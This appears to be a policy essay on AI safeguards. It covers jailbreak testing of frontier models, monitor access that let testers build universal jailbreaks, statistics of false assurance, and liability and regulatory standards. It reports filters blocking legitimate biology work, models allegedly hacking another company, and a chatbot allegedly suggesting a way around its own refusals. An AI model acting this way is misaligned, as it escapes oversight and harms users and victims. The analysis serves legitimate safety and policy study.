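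OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers. The company's program for biologists covers select institutions that have service agreements with it, while its cybersecurity program also accepts individuals. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu describes applying to Anthropic's program as a developer already enrolled in OpenAI's.

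Vetting uses information that a request doesn't contain, such as whether the person has a laboratory and an employer who can confirm it. Vetting also makes the remaining flags more informative. If professionals accounted for 80% of the 500,000 harmless flags in the earlier example and all of them moved to a vetted program, about 1 flag in 1,050 would be real, up from 1 in 5,300. That is still too few real flags to treat a flag as evidence against anyone.

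The programs do the least for people without an institution behind them, such as an independent researcher, a student on an unusual project or a volunteer who maintains free software. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of U.S. organizations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad. A capable biologist in Nairobi or São Paulo therefore had to use Opus. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announces cheaper plans for academic laboratories, but notes that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to Opus models for the time being.

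Vetting is also weaker against the attackers Anthropic worries about most. The company cites a U.S. intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programs, and a state can have real scientists with real credentials apply for access. Admitting only American organizations reduces that danger but excludes every honest scientist elsewhere.

Some organizations can't accept Anthropic's 30-day retention of conversations. It is awkward for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want Anthropic to store its secret questions. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, and it lets some customers avoid retention until that system is ready.

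### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic defends the broad filters by saying it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built better ones. The dates support this, since the improved biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch and the improved cybersecurity filter after 84. If Anthropic had waited for both, programmers, lawyers and everyone else whose work rarely triggers a filter would have gone without the model for almost three months.

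Biologists were hardly worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release, because the fallback gave them the model they would have been using anyway. The exceptions were developers whose software received refusals instead of answers, and anyone who lost time working out why a harmless question had failed. On the cost-raising view, a safeguard is worth deploying if it keeps most of a product's value, leaves affected users about as well off as before, and makes the release safe enough.

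The defense of the filters justifies a temporary burden on legitimate users, but some of that burden has lasted. Professional biology was still off limits in Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's tests show losses elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. By November the gap was smaller on a different test, of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A toxicologist still loses out despite that small gap, because the filters intervene on exactly the tasks she needs.

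## GPT-5.6 Sol and the risk of false assurance

Filters that get in the way of so much legitimate work are easier to justify if they also keep attackers out. In July 2026, two tests of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed to give conflicting results on whether its filters did. When OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, it reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing. The following week, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 jailbreaks on the model and found no universal jailbreak in any area.

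Both results are probably right. The danger is that somebody sees only the second, takes it to mean the model is safe, and makes a decision on that basis.

### Four tests of one model

OpenAI first gave Sol to a few companies on June 26, as part of its dealings with the US government. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI called the safeguards its "most robust safety stack to date". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the public release, rates Sol "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, one level below "Critical". Four groups of testers attacked the safeguards that summer.

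| Tester | When | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Before release | Its own system | Over 700,000 processor hours | Best universal jailbreak solved 10% of hacking tasks, then 0% after a fix |
| Four private organizations | From June 3 | A copy of the product, plus the monitor's reasoning and live verdicts | More than a month | OpenAI says it dealt with every finding |
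| UK AISI | Several rounds before release | The monitor's reasoning, its exact rules and live verdicts | Often hours per jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| FAR.AI | Week of July 13 | Ordinary API | 1,500 prepared jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak |

Most of the public detail about UK AISI's test comes from OpenAI, because UK AISI's blog had no post about it by late October. The "monitor" is a second model that reviews suspicious conversations and blocks dangerous answers. UK AISI's testers could read its reasoning and see immediately how it had judged each attempt, which a real attacker couldn't do. Their jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which Sol looked for software flaws and wrote exploits, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to make Sol any worse at hacking.

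FAR.AI's testers had no such help. They sent only prepared messages and didn't let Sol carry out tasks. Timm and colleagues left out some adaptive attacks, including an automated one that UK AISI had published in February. UK AISI says it generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's strict definition of a universal jailbreak also excluded any that worked on only two-thirds of the requests in an area.

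The system had also changed between the two tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, so those jailbreaks probably no longer worked on the version FAR.AI attacked. UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's result is therefore good evidence about people who combine publicly known tricks, while UK AISI's shows what experts can do with inside information. Neither shows how long a skilled attacker without that information would need, which is what a developer most wants to know.

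The previous model, GPT-5.5, had produced the same pair of results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak.

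### What a clean test can show

Cormac Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) makes the general argument that an attack can prove a system insecure but no test can prove it secure. Researchers who break published defenses hold the same view. One successful attack therefore refutes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient. Herley also concludes that nothing can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, since that would take proof that the system is secure without it. So new attacks can justify adding safeguards, but no test result can justify removing one.

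A developer can avoid this by asking how much harm a safeguard prevents, which can be estimated at least roughly from evidence. Anthropic asked this question when it let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, partly because another of its models already did that for any user.

A clean test is still worth something. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every T hours. Then

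Chance of finding none in N hours = e^(−N/T)

If testers need T hours on average to find a jailbreak, the chance that they find none in N hours falls to 5% when N is about three times T. After N hours without a success, testers can therefore be about 95% confident that T is at least N/3. People spent about 1,736 hours on the new Anthropic classifier system that uses the least compute without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that finding one takes at least about 580 hours on average.

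If finding a jailbreak took exactly 580 hours on average, an attacker who gave up after 40 hours would have about a 7% chance of success. But among 50 such attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%, and that person can post the jailbreak for the others. The developer could truthfully report 1,736 hours of testing without a jailbreak even if the safeguard was almost certain to fail within weeks.

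The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers. If a safeguard is weak only against attacks that learn from its responses, a test with fixed prompts won't find the weakness, however long it runs. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published six days after Sol's release, reports that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer show improvement. Yet its earlier models were highly vulnerable to a new automated attacker OpenAI had trained.

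The amount of effort put into finding jailbreaks can also mislead. OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor hours to search for jailbreaks of Sol. With the best universal jailbreak from that search, Sol solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, before OpenAI fixed the weakness. UK AISI's testers often needed only hours to find jailbreaks that appeared to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI doesn't say how well Sol did on CyberGym with those jailbreaks, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but a reader who knew only how long OpenAI had searched would have expected UK AISI to find much less.

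### How a true statement misleads

False assurance can begin with an accurate sentence, such as "testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours". Someone summarizes it as "testers found no universal jailbreak", and the next person writes "the model resists jailbreaks". An executive, customer or official then reads this as "the model is safe" and approves a wider release, hires fewer reviewers or exempts the product from a rule. This can happen without anyone lying, and the last reader can't recover the missing details from what they see.

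FAR.AI tried to prevent false assurance by writing that the clean results for Sol and Fable 5 do "not guarantee security". Some coverage of Sol was also careful, such as AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, which put OpenAI's claim of strong safeguards next to UK AISI's jailbreaks. But leaderboards are popular because they reduce a long report to a few numbers, and most people who see a zero in the jailbreaks column won't read the limitations.

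OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This doesn't mean that an attacker is ten times less likely to succeed, because a developer can block more activity simply by using a broader definition of what is harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards cause more friction for harmless users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The cyber detection rate is a better measure of protection than the tenfold increase in blocking, and it means that about one case in five was left to other layers.

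Safeguard tests can also give false assurance after the model changes. In August, OpenAI released updated models with the same set of safeguards it had described in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Reusing safeguards is reasonable if somebody tests them again with each new model, because a July report can't show how well they work on a model released in August.

### Can a partial safeguard be worse than none?

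Some critics of partial safeguards argue that they do more harm than having none, because they encourage people to take risks. Whether this is true depends on how much the safeguard prevents and how much extra exposure it leads to:

Harm = harm at this level of exposure with no safeguard × (1 − share the safeguard prevents)

A safeguard that prevents 80% of the harm increases total harm only if it leads the developer to increase exposure more than fivefold, for instance by selling to many more customers or connecting the model to more tools. In the first section's worked example, the safeguard prevented about 6% of the harm, so increasing exposure by about 6.5% would cancel the benefit. The false-assurance argument is therefore strongest for rare catastrophes, where the people a safeguard fails to stop can do most of the damage.

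If the developer would have kept the model private without the safeguard, the safeguarded release should be compared with no release, as in the first section, and the benefits of release count in the safeguard's favor. OpenAI argues that Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers exploit them.

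Showing that a safeguard did more harm than good would require evidence that the decision to release the model depended on it, that the developer overrated it, and that the release caused more harm than benefit.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treated safeguards as a reason to sell their models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because of the filters that set it apart from Mythos 5. OpenAI wrote that it had put safeguards on the GPT-5.6 models to "sufficiently minimize" the risks that came with their High ratings.

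It is harder to show that OpenAI overrated Sol's safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that UK AISI had broken them in every round, and it wrote that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It also gave reasons for the release that apply even if the filters sometimes fail. An attacker has to get through several steps to cause severe harm, and OpenAI can ban accounts that keep trying. It had already said in its June preview announcement that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse.

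OpenAI's most questionable reason for releasing Sol turned out to be its conclusion that the model did not reach the Critical level, which had little to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI based this conclusion on tests in which Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. On July 25, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked another company earlier that month. Experts told her that the models might have crossed into a category for which OpenAI's policy was supposed to require a pause in development. The unreleased model may have done most of the work, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about Sol. But a company can test a model's jailbreak resistance carefully and still be wrong about how dangerous the model is once someone gets through.

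There is also little sign that OpenAI relaxed its other precautions because it trusted the filters. It says it keeps running automated searches for jailbreaks after release and has a team ready to respond to new ones. The critics' argument also assumes that a company without good safeguards would hold its model back, but SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 anyway.

No widely reported disaster has followed from a jailbreak of Sol or Fable 5. The models were released too recently for this to be strong evidence, but it means the case against partial safeguards rests on what could happen. That case justifies giving a safeguard no more credit in a release decision than its test results support, but not removing it from a model the company will sell anyway.

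### Making claims harder to misread

The simplest remedy is to state the effort, access, methods and date with every claim. For Sol, two sentences would be enough: "In the week of July 13, 2026, none of 1,500 prepared jailbreaks sent through the ordinary API was universal. Before release, testers who could see the monitor's reasoning built universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours, and OpenAI has worked to block those they reported." This is harder to shorten to "safe", although a press office could still quote only the first sentence.

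Outside testers help because they gain nothing from a clean result. But UK AISI tests OpenAI's models by agreement, with whatever access and time the company provides, and most of what the public knows about this test comes from OpenAI. The released version can also differ from the one tested. After GPT-5.5, a developer that reports fixing a jailbreak should say who checked the fix. OpenAI's account of Sol doesn't say whether UK AISI confirmed that the jailbreaks it found had stopped working.

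It is hard to know whether any regulator has accepted a developer's claims without testing them, because agencies rarely publish what they checked. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before the US government let the model return. For Sol, *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (Khaleej Times, 2026), citing AFP, said the government had reportedly approved the broader launch. Customers can learn little from such an approval unless officials also say what they tested and what they found. Less than four weeks earlier, the government had forced Fable 5 off the market over a narrow jailbreak, yet it apparently accepted Sol after OpenAI had reported several universal ones. OpenAI's limited preview and its fixes may explain the difference, but there is no published standard that explains it.

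Developers could also disclose the jailbreaks that testers find. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details so that users can install the fix. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far such practices can work for AI safeguards. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, so publishing the exact method would mostly help attackers.

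They can still benefit from being told that a jailbreak exists, what it unlocked, how long it took to find and whether the developer has fixed it. FAR.AI roughly follows this approach. It removed operational details from the public version of its report and offers the full version on request to governments, developers and established researchers.

However, disclosure can make a company look less safe than a competitor that discloses nothing. OpenAI's system card contains an embarrassing paragraph about universal jailbreaks because OpenAI gave UK AISI's experts inside access to its safeguards. A competitor that invited nobody would have nothing to disclose, and a customer who only counted reported jailbreaks would choose the competitor. Buyers and officials should therefore treat the absence of reported jailbreaks as a good sign only if capable testers have tried to find some.

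### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

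A developer that announced "no universal jailbreak found" but hid one that another tester had found could be in legal trouble, even if the statement was literally true of one test. It would be hard to accuse OpenAI of this over Sol, because it published UK AISI's results in the same document as its own claims. The law thus gives companies a reason to publish unfavorable results along with favorable ones.

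Its reach is limited, however. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a misleading claim about resistance to ordinary criminal hackers may fall outside the rule. The rule also doesn't apply to testers, journalists and officials who shorten a developer's careful statement. A company that sincerely misreads its own clean test is probably protected by the good-faith exemption if its reading was reasonable, although its mistake could lead to the same risky release as a lie.

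## What the law asks of safeguards: reasonable care or robustness

SB 53's rule on misleading statements governs what developers say about their safeguards. Whether the safeguards have to work is a separate legal question, which can be framed as a test of reasonable care or of robustness. A developer passes a reasonable-care test by taking the precautions a prudent developer would have taken, while a safeguard passes a robustness test only if it holds when somebody attacks it. If a company spends millions on a filter and an expert gets past it in a week, the company has probably taken reasonable care, but its filter has failed a robustness test.

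### Judge Hand's formula

The best-known American statement of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner shared the blame for leaving nobody aboard. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

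B < P × L

Under the formula, nobody has to prevent every accident. A filter that attackers sometimes beat still lowers the probability of harm, so the formula compares the filter's cost with the fall in probability times the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that costs its victims $500 million. The table shows three precautions, added one after another, and what each would be worth if the attack cost $50 billion instead.

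| Precaution | Cost per year | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected loss avoided ($500 million attack) | Expected loss avoided ($50 billion attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | $1 million | Falls from 1% to 0.6% | $2 million | $200 million |
| Add another filter | $1.5 million | Falls from 0.6% to 0.5% | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Withhold the model | $50 million | Falls from 0.5% to zero | $2.5 million | $250 million |

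If the attack would cause $500 million in harm, the developer has to add one filter, even though it removes only 40% of the risk, but doesn't have to add another or withhold the model. If the attack would cause $50 billion in harm, every precaution is worth its price, and a prudent developer would withhold the model. The formula therefore gives the same result as the cost-raising view for ordinary crime and nearly the same result as the robustness view for catastrophes.

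The result depends heavily on L. Experts could disagree by a factor of 100 about the damage from a biological attack, which is the difference between the last two columns. Hand conceded in a 1949 opinion that people can seldom measure these quantities. In practice, courts use the formula to organize an argument rather than to get a precise answer. A fair estimate of the burden should also include the burden on legitimate users, since a filter that is cheap to run can still hinder the chemists it blocks.

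### When a whole industry is careless

A company accused of carelessness often replies that it did what everyone else in its business does. Hand considered this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have brought them weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios. Hand held the owners responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

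The rule prevents AI companies from setting their own legal standard by all being equally lax. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed against cheap jailbreaks for chemical weapons, and neither company could use the other's failure as an excuse. The comparison with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the same attacks, would hurt them more. A plaintiff could also use FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as evidence of what a careful developer already prevents.

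Proving that an entire industry has lagged is harder if no competitor has done better. The plaintiff then has to use expert witnesses to persuade a judge or jury that a method from a research paper would have worked in a commercial product. The company's lawyers would have a good reply, because Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses.

### Defective products and foreseeable misuse

Someone injured by a product can also sue on the ground that the product was defective, not only that its maker was careless. Courts in many American states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California is more generous to plaintiffs. A product is defective there if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may also have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

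Grok's image editing in January 2026 would be an easy case for showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, because three competing models refused every similar image-editing request that Reuters reporters tried. A sophisticated jailbreak is a harder case. Stronger filters exist, but the alternative has to be reasonable, and a filter that refuses nearly all biology questions may do users more harm than it prevents.

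In product law, "misuse" means using a product in a way its maker didn't intend, whether or not the user means any harm. The maker still has to allow for foreseeable misuse. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes because they know that some drivers will crash. Unforeseeable misuse can relieve the maker of responsibility, and a careless user may receive less compensation.

AI developers would struggle to argue that jailbreaks are unforeseeable. OpenAI wrote in Sol's system card that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and Anthropic expected people to find new ones when it deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4. Once a court accepted that a jailbreak was foreseeable, the parties would argue about whether the developer could have made the jailbreak much harder without an unreasonable burden.

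A court may also decide that a chatbot's answers are speech or a service, in which case product law might not apply. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The victim of a fraudster who jailbroke a model would have to show that the developer shares responsibility for the fraudster's deliberate crime, which courts often decide by asking whether the crime was foreseeable.

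### Raine v. OpenAI

In the most prominent case on these questions, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The safeguards at issue were meant to protect the user himself, unlike a filter against hackers.

The parents argue that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and that its design was defective. Fortune (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the parents' lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT suggested a way around its own refusals.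 In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately loosening its rules for such conversations.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors dating from years before he used it. It also argued that his misuse of the product, including "unforeseeable use", had contributed to the harm, and cited its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing its protective measures.

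The courts have not settled the dispute. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), whose summary does not list the cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on December 1, describes families who were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, with many claims that resemble those Meta had recently settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

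### Is an easy bypass misuse or a defect?

OpenAI's misuse argument has some basis in California law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI liability bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. If every successful bypass proved a defect, every language model on the market would be defective. The separate causation argument may be stronger, since the parents have to show that a safer design would have made a difference.

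The claim that the use was unforeseeable is weaker. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Its terms of use forbid users to get around the safeguards, which suggests it expected some to try, and it could hardly expect those terms to restrain a teenager in distress. If ChatGPT suggested the workaround, as the parents allege, it helped the teenager get around its own safeguards.

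The figure of 100 referrals supports both sides. The safeguard worked many times, as OpenAI says, but the system also had many opportunities to do more than repeat the same advice. When hackers use Claude, refusing a request is valuable partly because staff may notice and investigate. Under Hand's formula, a jury would have to compare the benefit of a stronger response, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person, with its burden. Ending the conversation suddenly may leave a person in crisis worse off, and human review of private conversations intrudes on many people who are in no danger.

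OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents about signs of acute distress. In strict product-liability cases, California lets juries hear about improvements a manufacturer made after an injury. The controls could therefore help the parents suing OpenAI show that a safer design was feasible, although OpenAI can answer that nobody has shown the controls would have prevented this death. Developers who fix jailbreaks quickly face the same difficulty, because each fix could be evidence that they could have made it earlier.

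The most sensible test of whether a bypass reveals a defect or is misuse is how much effort it took, compared with what similar products withstand. Grok produced images of people undressed in response to plain requests that its main competitors refused, which is a defect on almost any reading. Anthropic's final classifier system was bypassed once in testing, after 30 hours of skilled work, and a criminal who did the same would be responsible for most of the resulting harm. A person who copies a jailbreak from a forum falls between these cases. His effort is trivial, but a competent developer may not have seen the jailbreak yet, so the fairest test is how long it had been public and whether the developer had reasonable means of finding it.

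If the law considers how much effort it took to bypass a safeguard, every developer has a reason to make its safeguards harder to bypass. Developers would have little legal reason to improve a weak safeguard if every bypass counted as the user's misuse. Treating every bypass as a defect would punish the developer of the strongest filter as readily as the developer of the weakest.

### Laws written for advanced models

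Judges developed these rules for barges, tugs and cars. Since 2024, legislators have written laws specifically for the most capable AI models, but most of these laws do not specify how good a developer's safeguards must be.

| Law | Status | Operative words | What it requires of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | "reasonable care" | A duty to take care to prevent critical harm |
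| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | A public safety framework of the developer's own design, with penalties for breaking it |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | "write, implement, comply with" | The same, with higher penalties for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; audits begin in 2028 | "independent audit of compliance" | The same, with a yearly outside check |
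| California SB 813 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | "relevant to, but not conclusive of" | Nothing; a voluntary audit can serve as evidence |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | A commitment to safeguards that resist attack |

SB 1047 came closest to putting Hand's test into a statute. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance", and legislators changed the wording after Anthropic and others objected to parts of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false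 sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which leaves out the earlier bill's general duty of care. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework, but the developer decides how ambitious the framework is.

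New York initially went further. An early State Senate text of its RAISE Act would have required a written safety protocol before any release. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced that version with a text close to California's.

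In the New York State Senate's text of the amendments, reasonable care remains only in a statement of intent, which says that safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The binding provisions, like California's, require large developers to follow a framework they write themselves. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for later ones, but victims can't sue under the act.

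Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes laws of this kind as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose, which is accurate about most of their content but understates the effect of the penalty for breaking one's own framework. A large developer that promises to run a filter on every biology request has to run it. But the same penalty gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than one that commits to specific tests. A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in May would address this by setting minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

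The New York and Illinois acts also contain a version of the uplift test. They exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes large language models. A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeated a textbook, but not that a competitor's model would have given the same answer. The acts avoid a loophole in the Frontier Model Forum's and Anthropic's scales for rating jailbreaks, under which a jailbreak of one company's model looks harmless if another company's safeguards are weak.

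### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois passed its act by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets useful conditions for these audits. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

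The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, chiefly that it write, publish and follow its framework. Nothing in the act requires the auditor to attack a safeguard. A developer whose framework promises one automated test a year can pass by running that test, even if an expert could break the model in an afternoon. A good auditor might still help, because the framework has to describe how outsiders assess "the effectiveness of mitigations", and the audit report must evaluate the developer's internal controls. A reader who takes "independently audited" to mean that an outsider attacked the safeguards would be falsely reassured.

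California considered giving audits much more legal weight. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a developer sued over an injury could have escaped liability by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of those bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who rarely agree about liability, both opposed the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, immunity removes a company's incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss.

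A later version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, leaving the plaintiff to prove otherwise. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and approved by the governor on September 9, 2026, omits that presumption too and gives developers no protection from liability. It doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm.

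This rule treats an audit the way *The T.J. Hooper* treats industry custom, as evidence that a court may find insufficient. It is a better rule for breakable safeguards than the earlier version, because an auditor can examine a model in March and find nothing, and somebody can post a universal jailbreak in April. The earlier version would still have protected the developer after that, unless the certifier had withdrawn its approval before the injury.

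### Europe's robustness wording

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking and harmful retraining as examples of that pressure. The Code is the only text in the table that addresses attacks on safeguards.

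The word "sufficiently" keeps the Code's requirement from being a strict robustness rule. Under the Code, companies should also consider how they release a model, so a model available to 50 vetted laboratories may need less protection than one open to everyone. This leaves a regulator to decide how much resistance is enough. xAI signed the safety and security chapter in 2025, and a year later FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would cost $102 to find. If Grok can give dangerous help with chemical weapons, a safeguard that costs $102 to break is hard to call sufficient.

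The requirement is hardest to meet for developers of open-weight models, because refusal training alone can't withstand the harmful retraining that the Code lists. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, comes closer to meeting it.

The EU's newer ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent is closer to reasonable care, because it requires reasonable safety measures. That standard suits casual abuse, where a simple filter prevents most of the harm. The Code's stricter wording applies to the most dangerous abilities, where one successful misuse can do serious harm.

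### The faults of each test

Reasonable care fits the evidence about today's models better than robustness does, because a developer can meet the standard with safeguards that someone can beat. The developer must do more as the possible harm grows, and courts can consider the burden on legitimate users. However, the standard can end up requiring only what companies already do. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a judge to require more, but judges and juries may hesitate to overrule a whole industry on a technical question.

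Liability for carelessness also comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. In the example with a $50 billion attack, withholding the model costs $50 million a year and avoids an expected loss of $250 million. A developer worth $5 billion would lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss from a 0.5% risk is only $25 million a year. It would save money by releasing the model, even though a prudent developer would withhold it. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore least effective for the catastrophes where Hand's formula requires the most care.

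A reasonable-care standard may discourage developers from testing their safeguards, since a record of a known jailbreak helps a plaintiff prove that the developer foresaw the harm. Courts can counter this by treating a failure to look for jailbreaks as careless too.

A regulator can apply a robustness test before anyone is hurt, without guessing how many people want to build a weapon. One successful attack is enough to fail a safeguard. But a strict version would come close to banning capable models, because UK AISI's testers regularly find universal jailbreaks. The directive against Claude Fable 5 showed how disruptive it can be to act on a single narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 prototype would also have passed a test of robustness alone, even though it refused too many ordinary requests to be sold.

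American rules for child-resistant medicine packaging avoid both problems. Manufacturers test a package on children of about three and a half to four years old, and at least 80% of them must fail to open it within ten minutes, even though an adult shows them how halfway through. At least 90% of older adults must be able to open it. The rules allow for some children getting in, specify how long the children try and what help they get, and limit the inconvenience for adults.

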